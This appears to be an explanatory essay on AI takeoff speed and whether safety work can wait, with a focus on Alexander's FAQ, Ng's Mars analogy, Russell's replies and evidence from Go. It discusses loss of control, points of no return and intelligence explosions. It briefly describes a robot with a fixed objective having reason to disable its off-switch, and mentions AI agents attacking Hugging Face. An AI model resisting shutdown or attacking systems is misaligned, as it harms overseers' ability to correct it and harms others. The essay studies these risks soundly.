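# Takeoff Speed and Whether AI Safety Work Can Wait

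## What takeoff speed means and why it affects when to start

Takeoff is the transition of artificial intelligence (AI) from roughly human ability to superintelligence, meaning systems that far exceed the best humans in almost every intellectual task. Takeoff speed is how quickly that transition happens. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have argued over it since the 2000s, mostly because it affects how dangerous advanced AI would be and how much warning people would get. It also affects whether work on keeping such systems safe has to begin now or can wait until they are nearer.

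Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), an introduction for general readers, explains in section 2.2 how takeoff speed affects when to start planning. If takeoff lasts decades or centuries, Alexander wrote, people can worry about superintelligence later, and planning for it now is as silly as worrying about overpopulation on Mars (a comparison he took from the computer scientist Andrew Ng). If takeoff is moderate or hard, lasting days to a few years, he argued, nobody will have enough time to deal with the problem as it arises, so there is a case for planning beforehand.

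The argument is conditional, and Alexander did not claim to know whether takeoff would be slow or fast. Waiting under a slow takeoff makes sense only if later people will be at least as well placed to do the work. Alexander thought they would be, since they would have seen superintelligence coming for a long time and would have far more resources. Under a fast takeoff, even one lasting a week, starting early makes sense only if early work would help.

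The problem is mainly one of control, since a very capable AI system might pursue an objective in ways that conflict with what people want. Alignment research tries to prevent this by making AI systems behave according to the goals and limits their developers intend. Safety work includes alignment research as well as institution-building and policy, such as outside audits of AI companies or agreements between governments. An experiment on an existing model may take weeks and a treaty may take many years, so the right time to start may differ between kinds of safety work.

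### Timelines and takeoff

People often confuse timelines with takeoff. Timelines are estimates of how long it will be until the arrival of human-level AI, which many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI). Takeoff is the period between that arrival and superintelligence. The two have become easier to confuse because, as Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), people who give timelines now are typically estimating the time until some form of superintelligence, which includes both periods. "Superintelligence in ten years" could mean nine years of waiting and one of takeoff, or the reverse. Anyone who plans to start work when human-level AI appears would have one year before superintelligence in the first case and nine in the second.

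Sam Altman's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), a statement by the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, arranged the possibilities in a two-by-two matrix. AGI could come soon or far in the future, and the takeoff that followed could be slow or fast. Each of the four combinations is coherent:

| | Short takeoff | Long takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Human-level AI soon** | AI takes over AI research in 2027, and superintelligence follows within months | Human-level AI arrives within a few years, but the world changes slowly for decades |
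| **Human-level AI late** | Human-level AI arrives two decades from now, and superintelligence one to twelve months later | A gradual takeoff runs from 2150 to 2200 |

Three of these combinations have had defenders. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that an AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff would likely arrive in 2027. One of the simple models they consulted put superintelligence about a year away if software improvements alone can drive a takeoff. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a model in 2023 that produced the late-and-short combination. As Alexander reported in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (2023), the model put human-level AI at about 2043, and Davidson's best guess was that superintelligence would follow one to twelve months later.

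Expecting AGI soon but a long takeoff may be the most common view among people who are relaxed about AI. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, suspects it is. She wrote in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026) that many people who are unworried about catastrophe now expect AGI very soon and its effects on the real world very late. The economist Tyler Cowen gave one reason to expect late effects in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025). Slow-moving, inefficient and government-subsidised sectors make up a large share of the economy, and he did not expect them to adopt AI quickly or use it well. His argument is about how quickly AI is adopted, and a laboratory could in principle reach superintelligence while hospitals and schools were still working as before.

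A forecaster could expect takeoff to be both late and long. In the discussion of an online essay, *Gradual take-off implies shorter timelines*, one participant pointed out that a person could consistently expect a gradual takeoff between 2150 and 2200, while another could expect a sudden one next week.

The two durations may still be related. Altman linked short timelines to slow takeoff, arguing that an early arrival would leave less of a "compute overhang", a stock of unused computing power into which a new kind of AI could expand at once. Cotra thinks slower takeoff probably goes with a later arrival. Since informed people disagree about the direction of the link, a date for human-level AI is a poor guide to how long takeoff will last.

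The two periods also allow different work, because researchers would have the actual systems to study during takeoff, whereas before human-level AI they are preparing for something nobody has yet seen. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that time during takeoff is worth more, so people should be willing to give up some of the time before it to get more of it. Alexander's "later" depends on having time during takeoff. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2100 and superintelligence a week afterwards has plenty of time, but has to use it before 2100.

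### What "slow" means

Alexander loosely adapted his account from *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom's slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, his moderate one months or years, and his fast one minutes to days. Alexander's fast takeoff takes days or weeks. Fast and slow takeoffs are also called "hard" and "soft". Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely and a slow one merely possible.

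Other writers use the same words for different lengths of time. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, called a takeoff slow if it took years or decades, and fast if it took months, weeks or days. Three years is slow on their scale but moderate on Bostrom's. They argued that slow takeoffs are safer, because researchers would understand the threat better and public concern would bring far more people to the work. Three years may well be safer than three weeks, but it might still not be enough for people who had put the work off.

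A third meaning sets no fixed length for takeoff. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed defining slow takeoff by economic growth. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. At 3% a year, roughly the recent rate, doubling takes about 23 years. The definition therefore requires a period of growth without modern precedent, which would be hard to miss, before the explosive period. But the first period need not be long. If output doubled between the start of 2030 and the end of 2033, and doubled again during 2034, the takeoff would still count as slow.

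By this standard, almost every past acceleration in economic growth was slow. Daniel Kokotajlo, in an analysis for the research project AI Impacts, looked for times when world output doubled over some period without first having doubled over a period four times as long. He found only two apparent cases, both before 3000 BC, one of which coincided with the beginnings of agriculture. Even the Industrial Revolution was therefore slow in Christiano's sense. The definition also does not cover when people lose the ability to correct a mistake. If that happened inside a few companies or armed forces before AI had much effect on output, growth figures would show it too late or not at all.

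Partly through Christiano's influence, a "slow" takeoff has come to mean a smooth one, without sudden jumps in ability. A smooth takeoff can still be short. Alexander had used the term "slow takeoff" himself but came to call it a misnomer when he wrote about Davidson's model. In that model, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, with no sudden jump. Alexander compared the curve to the side of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down safely.

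Smooth progress may even bring powerful AI sooner. If early systems speed up research a little and later ones speed it up a lot, AI is more capable at any given date than it would be if it contributed nothing until a final breakthrough. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* (2024), the pseudonymous writer Raemon complained that policymakers would predictably take "slow" to mean they had more time, and proposed "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

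Cotra's 2026 definition measures takeoff speed by progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials and robotics. She asked how many years of progress, at the old human pace, each calendar year would bring once AI could do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers. On the fast view, AI that improves its own software becomes vastly superhuman within months and then produces centuries' worth of technology in months, weeks or days. On what she calls the slow view, the feedback also has to pass through factories and chip production, so it builds up more gradually, but the world is still unrecognisable within years. She suspects that many sceptics expect no takeoff at all.

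The length of a takeoff also depends on which standard of human-level AI marks its start. Cotra noted that people with the shortest timelines tend to have a milder kind of AGI in mind, so they predict a longer takeoff. Suppose that AI reaches a modest standard of human-level ability in 2027, a demanding one in 2033, and superintelligence in 2035. An observer who counts from the modest standard will report a takeoff of eight years, and one who counts from the demanding standard will report two, even though they agree about every date. Choosing a starting point is difficult because there is no agreed threshold and progress is uneven. *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away* (NDTV, 2026) quoted Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, as saying that AI systems were already superintelligent in many ways at mathematics but still fell short in aspects of common sense.

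The argument for waiting depends on takeoff being slow in Bostrom's sense, which means it lasts decades or centuries from the time AI systems are recognisably human-level. Smooth progress, or four years of rapid growth, is not enough. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Alexander reported that even Christiano, the best-known defender of gradual takeoff, gave a fast one a probability of about one third. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that by November 2026 Christiano saw a reasonable chance that AI would, within six months, cause either a disaster killing very large numbers of people or the overthrow of the government. It added that most people in the AI safety community thought such extreme risks were more likely to be a few years away. Both estimates leave far less time than the decades that Alexander's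 "later" requires.

### The window and the lead time

Whether a piece of safety work can wait depends on two lengths of time. The window runs from a recognisable signal that the work is needed (date S) to the point after which people can no longer correct their mistakes (date P). The lead time (L) runs from starting the work to having its result in use. Deferral, which means leaving the work until AI is closer to the dangerous level, is safe only if the window is longer than the lead time, or P − S > L. Any delay between the signal and the start of work uses up part of the window. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, since people also have to act on the signal and the work has to succeed.

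In the simplest case, human-level AI is the signal and superintelligence is the point of no correction, so the window is the takeoff itself. If takeoff lasts fifty years, a government can wait for the signal and still set up a regulator that needs ten years to become effective. If takeoff lasts three years, the same regulator comes seven years too late, although a technical safeguard that takes six months to develop and install would still be ready in time. The test therefore applies to each piece of work separately, because the same takeoff can leave enough time for some work but not all of it.

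The window may not start or end when the takeoff does. The signal could come well before human-level AI, as it does in Alexander's slow scenario, where people notice the trend decades ahead. It could also come late or go unrecognised. And people could lose the ability to change course before superintelligence exists. Mowshowitz distinguishes the "point of no return", after which human decisions can no longer in practice change how things turn out, from the moment when AI systems are visibly in charge. The first could come some time before the second, while workplaces and governments still ran much as usual.

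Some researchers place the end of the window earlier still. In October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and more than a dozen co-authors published a paper on the possibility of an "intelligence explosion", by which they mean a sharp acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They think the most likely source is AI that automates AI research. They warned that the opportunities to act may close once such an explosion starts, as Moskovsky Komsomolets (2026) reported in *Godfathers of AI warn of a rapid "intelligence explosion"*. If they are right, most of the window lies before the explosion, and safety work that starts only when the explosion begins will start too late.

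Lead times can also shrink if AI helps with the work, but some parts of safety work are hard to speed up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that an intelligence explosion would require institutions to make decisions far faster than they were designed to, and that without preparation there would be no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error. Cotra said in an interview with Robert Wiblin (2026) that before the "crunch time" in which AI begins to automate AI research, people should concentrate on the things that inherently take a long time.

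## The comparison with overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng made the comparison in a 2015 interview. He had taught AI at Stanford and built AI systems at Google, and was then at Baidu, the Chinese search company. (Alexander's *FAQ* wrongly places him at Facebook.) The interview was partly about warnings from Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and others that AI might wipe out humanity. According to Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. In a few hundred years, he said, people might have colonised Mars and be dying of pollution there, and somebody could ask how he could fail to care about them. He answered that "it's just not productive to work on that right now." He said evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, too far off for him to know how to work on it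 productively.

Ng had a technical reason for thinking human-level AI was far off. When the interviewer asked him to project faster computers forward by forty years, he replied that it would need significantly different algorithms. By then, translation systems had been trained on nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and they still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that people must learn in a very different way.

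Ng repeated the comparison for at least two years. He used it at a conference in San Francisco on 9 March 2016, the day after Google's AlphaGo first beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reported that he accepted that robots might some day be intelligent enough to worry about. He did not object to committees studying the matter, but he did not want to be on one. In a Quora answer, *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, he added that "we haven't even landed on the planet yet!" and complained that fear of killer AI was leading policymakers to spend resources on a phantom. In 2017 he told an audience at Stanford's business school that he saw no clear path to sentient AI and that it might take hundreds or thousands of years (Lynch 2017).

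The comparison combines four claims about dangerous AI:

- It is remote, probably by centuries.
- It depends on steps that nobody has yet taken. Mars cannot be overpopulated until people have landed, settled and multiplied there, and human-level AI needs algorithms that nobody has invented.
- Nobody can do anything useful about it yet.
- There will be time to deal with it later, once people can see it coming.

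Only the claim about having time later concerns takeoff speed. The other three could all be true of an AI that reached human level in 2300 and became superintelligent a week later. Ng hardly argued for the claim about time, saying of overpopulation on Mars only that "we'll have to deal with it" when it came. The comparison makes the claim persuasive mostly because people imagine a colony filling up over generations.

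If human-level AI is far off, it can make sense to wait even if takeoff is fast, as long as people start preparing well before it arrives. But that requires confidence about the date, and Ng's Quora answer gives a reason to doubt such confidence. He wrote that everyone in the field was hoping for a breakthrough and that "none of us can predict when there will be one." Alexander cited a survey in which leading AI scientists on average expected human-level AI as early as 2040.

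Ng's claim that nobody could yet do useful work had some support even among people who took the danger seriously. In *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a 2015 discussion on the forum LessWrong ("UFAI" means unfriendly AI), one participant who had looked into the subject still thought the claim was accurate in the ordinary sense of "productive". Another said Ng did not see a fruitful open problem, and described this as a separate objection from the dispute over dates. The economist Robin Hanson has made a much fuller case for waiting.

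### The Martian population calculation

Alexander's main reply was the conditional one about takeoff speed, but in a parenthesis he also took the comparison literally. He imagined that Mars can support 10 billion people, and that 100 colonists arrive and double in number every twenty years. The Martians decide to worry about overpopulation only when the planet is 75% full. By his arithmetic in the *Superintelligence FAQ*, they reach that point after 458 years and the limit after 464, so they have wasted centuries and have six years left to solve a planetary crisis. He concluded that exponential trends move faster than people think, so people need to start worrying about them early.

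The dates are wrong, although the moral survives. After t years the population is 100 × 2^(t/20), which gives:

- 75% full: t = 20 × log₂(7.5 billion ÷ 100) ≈ 523 years
- 100% full: t = 20 × log₂(10 billion ÷ 100) ≈ 532 years

The Martians therefore have about eight years. Alexander's dates roughly fit a limit of one billion, which the colony would reach after 465 years.

The mistake does little harm because the size of the limit has no effect on the length of the warning. Let the colony start with N people, double every T years and have a limit of K. It reaches a fraction f of the limit after T × log₂(fK/N) years and the limit itself after T × log₂(K/N) years. Subtracting one from the other removes both N and K:

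time left = T × log₂(1/f)

If 10,000 colonists had landed instead of 100, Mars would have filled up 133 years sooner, but the Martians who waited for 75% would still have had eight years. The warning depends only on the doubling time and on how full the planet is when they start work. With a doubling time of twenty years:

| Martians start work when Mars is | Population | Years since landing | Years left |
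|---|---|---|---|
| 75% full | 7.5 billion | 523 | 8 |
| 10% full | 1 billion | 465 | 66 |
| 1% full | 100 million | 399 | 133 |

The formula also gives the latest safe starting point for work with a known lead time. If a solution takes L years, the Martians have to start by the time the planet is 2^(−L/T) full. For a solution that takes fifty years, that is about 18%, so they would have to begin a costly programme against overcrowding while more than four-fifths of the planet was empty, and many of them would probably object.

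A faster trend leaves less time at every threshold. If the population doubled every year, starting at 1% would leave less than seven years and starting at 75% would leave five months.

The calculation is a weaker reply to Ng than it first looks. It only rules out waiting until Mars is nearly full, and Ng was talking about a planet on which nobody had landed. A century after landing, Mars has 3,200 people and more than 400 years left before it is full, so any Martian who had spent a career on overpopulation would have wasted it. Even the cautious Martians who act at 1% can ignore the problem for 399 years.

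The Mars comparison causes more trouble for Alexander's concession that a slow takeoff would make present planning silly. A colony that takes over five centuries to fill is slow by Bostrom's standard, yet the Martians have only eight years left once the population reaches 75% of the limit. If the population had grown linearly over the same 532 years, they would have had 133. The slow takeoff in the *FAQ* avoids this problem because its progress is linear, with machines gaining two points a year on an imaginary IQ scale. So a slow takeoff is a safe reason to wait only if progress is roughly steady, or if people respond while AI capabilities are still low.

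Population growth usually slows before it reaches a limit, as food and space run short or because people choose to have fewer children. Growth in the world's population has been slowing since the 1960s. Under the logistic model, a standard description of growth towards a limit, the growth rate is proportional to the room that remains. A Martian population that followed this curve, with the same initial growth rate, would take about 53 years to go from 75% to 95% of the limit and about a century to go from 75% to 99%. Steady doubling would take it from 75% to the limit in only eight years. But some of the slowing might come from hunger, in which case the extra decades would be part of the crisis and of little use as warning.

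AI is harder to fit to the formula because there is no agreed limit, so nobody can say whether today's systems are at 1% or 75% of it. The physical limits of computing are a poor choice, since AI could become dangerous long before it reached them. The limit that matters is the level at which people would lose control, and nobody knows where that is. The Martians can also count their population and measure its growth, so they could agree in advance to act at 1% and would know when they had reached it. AI has no equivalent count, and whether its progress gives any usable signal is disputed. People could therefore intend to start AI safety work early and still start too late, whereas Alexander's Martians fail only through complacency.

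### Stuart Russell's reply

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who wrote the leading textbook on AI, answered Ng by name in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), an article adapted from his book *Human Compatible*. He argued that the right time to worry about a serious problem depends on both when it will arrive and how long a solution will take. In his example, if astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, people would start an emergency project at once rather than wait until 2068, because nobody could say in advance how much time the project needed.

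This reply does not depend on takeoff speed. Russell was concerned with the lead time rather than the length of the window, which was Alexander's concern. Alexander noticed the difference in *Book Review: Human Compatible* (2020), where he wrote that Russell was defending a much weaker proposition than Bostrom's and was not assuming a very fast takeoff.

Russell did not think superintelligence was close, either. In 2016, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni surveyed his colleagues, found that 67.5% expected superintelligence to be more than 25 years away, and treated that as beyond the foreseeable horizon. Russell was among that 67.5%. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied that by the same reasoning people should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

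The asteroid comparison answers well the claim that a remote problem can wait, but not Ng's complaint that there was nothing useful to do. Astronomers would know when the asteroid would hit and roughly what a solution had to do, which is move it. Ng was saying that AI researchers knew neither. Russell had addressed this more directly in the slides for a 2017 talk, *Provably Beneficial AI*. He suggested that if controlling human-level AI was too hard to work on, researchers could start with something simpler, such as a personal assistant or a smart home, or build simulations in which disasters could safely happen.

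A robot with a fixed objective has a reason to disable its off-switch, since it cannot achieve the objective once it is switched off. Russell and his colleagues modelled a robot that aims to serve its owner's preferences but is uncertain what they are, and tries to learn them by watching what the owner does. They proved that, within their model, this robot does best to let the owner switch it off, because the owner will do so only if that leads to a better outcome by the owner's own standards. The result is some evidence that people could do productive safety work in 2017, although a theorem about an idealised robot is a long way from a safe system. Alexander's review pointed to a large gap in the approach, which is that the robot has to start with some range of guesses about what people might want. If the range is too narrow, it may never include the truth, and if it is too wide, the robot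 can never learn anything useful. Russell acknowledged that no working example had solved this.

Russell also objected to the choice of Mars. The joke depends on the idea that nobody would seriously try to move billions of people there, but companies and governments were already spending huge sums on making AI more capable. He thought a better comparison was a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there.

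This changes the problem as well as the amount of effort. Overpopulation would come centuries after the first landing, but a lack of air would kill the first settlers almost immediately, so the plan for air has to be ready before launch. The two men disagreed about whether dangerous AI resembles the shortage of air or the shortage of space, and changing the analogy does not settle that. The point about investment is stronger, because many people were in fact trying hard to take the steps that Ng described as not yet taken. Russell's complaint that there was "very little thought" about what would happen if they succeeded is less true now than in 2019. Constantin (2026) noted in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* that the European Union's AI Act now lists loss of control as a systemic risk.

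Missing steps can also be discovered suddenly. In both the talk and the article with Dafoe, Russell gave the example of the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who on 11 September 1933 dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction the next day, though detailed designs for reactors and bombs came only some years later. So an eminent expert can be wrong about what is missing, but Russell picked this example because it is so striking, and it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

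The two sides may have been closer than their rhetoric suggests. Russell ended his chapter on the debate with a passage in which sceptics and believers both want a couple of bright people to start on the preliminary work, and neither wants to panic or ban AI research. Ng's committees are broadly consistent with that position.

### Ng's later position

Ng still rejects the idea that AI could cause human extinction, but he no longer relies on the same argument. His *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, from December 2023, was about probability, whereas the Mars comparison was about time. He multiplied three estimates for the next hundred years: a chance below 0.1% that a leading AI system would adopt a goal that involved wiping out humanity, a chance below 1% that other AI systems would fail to catch it, and a chance below 1% that it would gain the means.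 The product is below one in ten million. Ng called this a hypothetical illustration with debatable assumptions, and the result is very sensitive to them. If each chance were 10%, the product would be one in a thousand, ten thousand times higher.

In the same statement he asked Congress to fund government agencies to work out concrete risk scenarios, including catastrophic ones, and estimate their odds. He evidently no longer believed that there was nothing useful to do. In February 2026 he said that AGI, which he defined as AI able to do any intellectual task a human can, was decades away, according to PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI*. That is much sooner than the centuries he had mentioned earlier, though the two are not strictly comparable because his earlier remarks were about AI becoming evil or sentient.

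In September 2026, after a researcher's resignation from Anthropic had set off a new round of warnings, Ng called fears of extinction "much more science fiction than science". He accepted that AI posed real risks, including in cybersecurity, and spoke of "practical engineering problems" for the industry to work on, as NDTV's *Much More Science Fiction Than Science* reported. NDTV Profit's *A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make* (2026) quoted him as saying in New Delhi on 22 October that there was "important engineering work to be done to corral the AI systems." Asked about an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents had attacked the code-hosting platform Hugging Face, he said it had exposed engineering problems that people could solve. He compared AI to aviation, where engineers cannot control aircraft perfectly but have made them much safer by repeatedly finding and fixing problems,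 and said, "We are now in the middle of that process with AI."

Ng now sees the process as already under way, so he has come close to Russell's view that useful work is possible now. He differs from Russell over what the work is for and how it will go. Aviation became safe through repeated failure. Each crash destroyed one aircraft, investigators had months to find the cause, and manufacturers could correct the design before building many more. The same method would work for AI as long as failures stay small enough to survive and there is time to learn from one system before a much more capable one replaces it. A takeoff of a few weeks might not leave time for even one round of this, while a takeoff of fifty years would allow many.

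## How much time each kind of takeoff leaves

Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* gives dates for a slow takeoff and a moderate one. He invented a scale loosely resembling IQ, on which a rat scores 10 and Einstein 200, but warned that real IQ does not work like this. In his slow takeoff, computers are as smart as rats in 2020 and gain two points a year.

| Level AI reaches | Score | Date Alexander gave | Date at two points a year |
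|---|---|---|---|
| Rat | 10 | 2020 | 2020 |
| Chimp | 30 | 2035 | 2030 |
| "Village idiot" | 60 | 2050 | 2045 |
| Average human | 100 | 2070 | 2065 |
| Einstein | 200 | 2120 | 2115 |
| As far above Einstein as Einstein is above the village idiot | 340 | 2190 | 2185 |

Alexander's dates are five years too late from the chimp onwards, because gaining 20 points at two points a year takes ten years, not fifteen. The later intervals are right, including the fifty years AI takes to get from the average human to Einstein.

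Because of these dates, Alexander thinks planning now would have little point if takeoff is slow. By 2050 people would have noticed the trend and could predict AI as smart as an average human twenty years ahead. From 2070 they would have fifty years in which some people were still smarter than the machines. In that time they could work with AI systems as equals, test and retest the systems' programming, and build institutions that promote cooperation. The AI of 2190 would count as superintelligent, but people would have expected it for well over a century.

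The fifty years depend on AI thinking at roughly human speed. In Alexander's case for a fast takeoff, somebody moves a human-level AI from hardware like AlphaGo's to a supercomputer two hundred times as powerful. Even if the AI became no smarter, it might think two hundred times faster and so do fifty years of thinking in three months. It would need even less time if it used its speed to improve itself.

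### The moderate takeoff

Alexander admitted that his slow scenario was "loading the dice". In that scenario, AI took fifteen years to get from rat to chimp and eighty-five to get from chimp to Einstein, although evolution covered the second distance much faster than the first. He therefore repositioned the animals and people on the line but kept the rate of two points a year.

| Level AI reaches | New score | Date |
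|---|---|---|
| Rat | 30 | 2020 |
| Chimp | 60 | 2035 |
| Village idiot | 90 | 2050 |
| Average human | 98 | 2054 |
| Einstein | 100 | 2055 |
| As far above Einstein as Einstein is above the village idiot | 110 | 2060 |

In the moderate takeoff, AI passes Einstein one year after it matches the average human, and it becomes superintelligent six years after matching the average human. In the slow takeoff, going from average human ability to superintelligence takes 120 years. If a ten-year effort to set up a regulator began when AI matched the average human, it would finish 110 years before superintelligence in the slow takeoff and four years after it in the moderate one.

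Technical progress is no faster in the moderate scenario, but the distance from the average human to Einstein is two points instead of 100. The conclusion therefore depends entirely on how wide the human range is compared with the range below it.

Part of the change comes from how Alexander defined superintelligence. He measured it by the gap between the village idiot and Einstein, so narrowing the human range also brought superintelligence closer. If AI becomes dangerous only when it is as far above Einstein as the average human is above a chimp, it would need a lead of 38 points on the rescaled line. It would reach that in 2074, twenty years after it matched the average human. A smaller lead might be enough, but a narrow human range does not by itself mean that people have only six years.

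### Whether the human range is narrow

Alexander's evidence for a narrow range came from evolution. Getting from the first rat-like creatures to chimps took about fifty million years and major redesigns of several brain structures, while getting from chimps to humans took only about five million years and very minor changes. The difference between the average human and Einstein is random variation, which took no further evolution.

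If AI progress kept to these proportions and took fifteen years to go from rat to chimp, it would take only eighteen months to go from chimp to human. Alexander's rescaled line allows nineteen years, which is much slower than his argument for the line implies. He made a similar calculation in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, scaling the seven million years between chimps and humans to the history of AI since 1955. He got about one year, though he called the comparison "very very unlikely and forced".

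Christiano objects that natural selection was not favouring technological ability in chimps. Fairly simple changes could therefore have made chimps much better at technology, and progress was quick once such changes began to aid survival. AI companies want useful systems all along, so they should find the easy improvements early and leave no large gains to be discovered later. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence since the 2000s, replied that the brains humans evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting each other turned out to be general enough to build nuclear plants. A small change in design can evidently bring many abilities at once, and AI developers might find such a change too.

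Christiano persuaded Alexander not to put much weight on the chimp comparison. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* criticises Christiano's reply, but its arguments moved its author only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

The argument from Einstein is weaker than the one from chimps. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* describes the argument, which is that AI should cross the human range very quickly because all humans have basically the same design, and then rejects it outright. The main reason, given in AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, is that harmful mutations enter the genome in every generation, so people would differ in ability however hard it was to improve on the best brains. Anyone can make a machine worse by breaking a random part, even if the machine was hard to design. Even a brain-dead person often has a brain very similar in structure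 to a healthy one.

The human range looks wide when measured by performance. AI Impacts cites a 1957 study in which the best researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. It also cites a Putnam mathematics competition in which a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. Training and interest probably account for some of these gaps, so they are an imperfect measure of what engineers would have to build.

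This kind of evidence changed Alexander's mind within a year or so. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex, he quoted his own passage on computer Go and called the evidence against it "overall very convincing". He suggested a "Zoological IQ" on which mice score 10, chimps 20, the village idiot 50, the average person 100 and Einstein 200. This is almost the scale he had dismissed in the *FAQ*, and an AI gaining two points a year on it would again take fifty years to get from the average person to Einstein.

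He also tried to check the idea against biology, without much success. In a sample of 46 men, brain volume ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, while chimps have 275 to 500. The spread among the men was nearly as large as the gap between the smallest of their brains and a large chimp's. But brain volume is a poor measure of intelligence. A measure that relates brain size to body size gives mice 0.5, chimps 2.5 and humans 7.5. The step from chimp to human is larger by subtraction (5 against 2), but the step from mouse to chimp is larger by division (five times against three), so these numbers can support either of Alexander's scales.

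Even if the range of human intelligence is wide, AI might cross it quickly. If humans are far above chimps, evolution produced an enormous gain in a short time, which Alexander took to suggest that intelligence is easy to increase once the basic design works. AI would then spend decades in the human range only if its progress stayed linear.

### Computer Go and more recent crossings

Alexander's other evidence for a moderate takeoff was the board game Go. In another version of the scenario, AI resembles a young child in 2047, is still below a smart adult in late 2065, and is far smarter than Einstein in 2066. He took this timeline from the history of computer Go and added fifty years. In 1997, a program called Handtalk beat an 11-year-old who gave it a large handicap. Until September 2015, no program had beaten a professional on equal terms. Six months later, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

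Match records collected by computer-go.info show a more gradual rise. In Go, a handicap is a set of extra stones that the weaker player places at the start, each worth roughly one grade of skill.

| Date | Program | Human opponent | Program's handicap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1997 | Handtalk | Three trainee professionals | 11 stones | Program won two games of three |
| August 2008 | MoGo | Myungwan Kim, 8-dan professional | 9 stones | Program won |
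| March 2012 | Zen | Masaki Takemiya, 9-dan professional | 4 stones | Program won |
| October 2015 | AlphaGo | Fan Hui, 2-dan professional | None | Program won 5–0 |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo | Lee Sedol, 9-dan professional | None | Program won 4–1 |

The "child" of 1997 was one of three young trainees whom *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* (computer-go.info) treats as strong amateurs, at 6-dan. Allowing for the handicap, the same source puts Handtalk near 6-kyu. Beginners start at about 30-kyu and work down to 1-kyu before reaching the dan grades, so Handtalk was already well inside the human range. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) found that programs were better than beginners by 1987 and reached superhuman level in 2017. If those dates were fifty years later, AI would spend at least three decades in the human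 range, from 2037 or earlier until 2067.

But the last stage was abrupt. On 23 March 2016, little more than a week after the match with Lee, Zen still needed a three-stone handicap to beat a 9-dan professional, and Facebook's program DarkForest lost with the same handicap. Anyone who had followed these other programs would have expected it to take a while before a program could play champions without a handicap. DeepMind did not announce its victory over Fan until 27 January 2016, so the public had about six weeks' notice before AlphaGo played Lee.

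For other abilities, AI Impacts estimates that AI took about fifty years to go from beginner to superhuman at chess, about twenty to go from beginner to high professional level at the computer game StarCraft, and three to go from untrained to trained human level at classifying images.

In a more recent case, AI crossed most of the human range in programming contests in well under two years. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o, released in May 2024, ranked at about the 11th percentile of competitors on the contest site Codeforces, and that o3, announced that December, ranked above the 99th. In September 2025 an OpenAI system solved all twelve problems from the world finals of the leading university contest, where the best human team solved eleven. AI improved at a similar pace in mathematics, where Google DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in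 July 2024 and gold-medal standard in July 2025.

These differences probably have more to do with methods and money than with the width of the range of human ability. Between about 2000 and 2006, faster processors did little for Go programs, because the programs could not use them well. A new search method changed that in 2006, programmers began using neural networks in late 2014, and large companies then put in far more money. In programming and mathematics, AI had general-purpose models and heavy investment from the start of its rapid rise. Computers can also often check answers in these fields, as they can in board games, so progress may not be as fast in political judgement or running a laboratory.

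### Uneven abilities

Each of these dates is for a single skill, whereas Alexander's scale puts all of intelligence on one line. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that no such line exists. Because AI's abilities are so uneven, about equally reasonable ways of weighting tasks could give very different overall scores. They note that language models already score above the human average on IQ tests. Taken literally, those results would put AI past 100 on Alexander's slow scale and mean that his fifty years had begun, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that the scores show human-level general intelligence.

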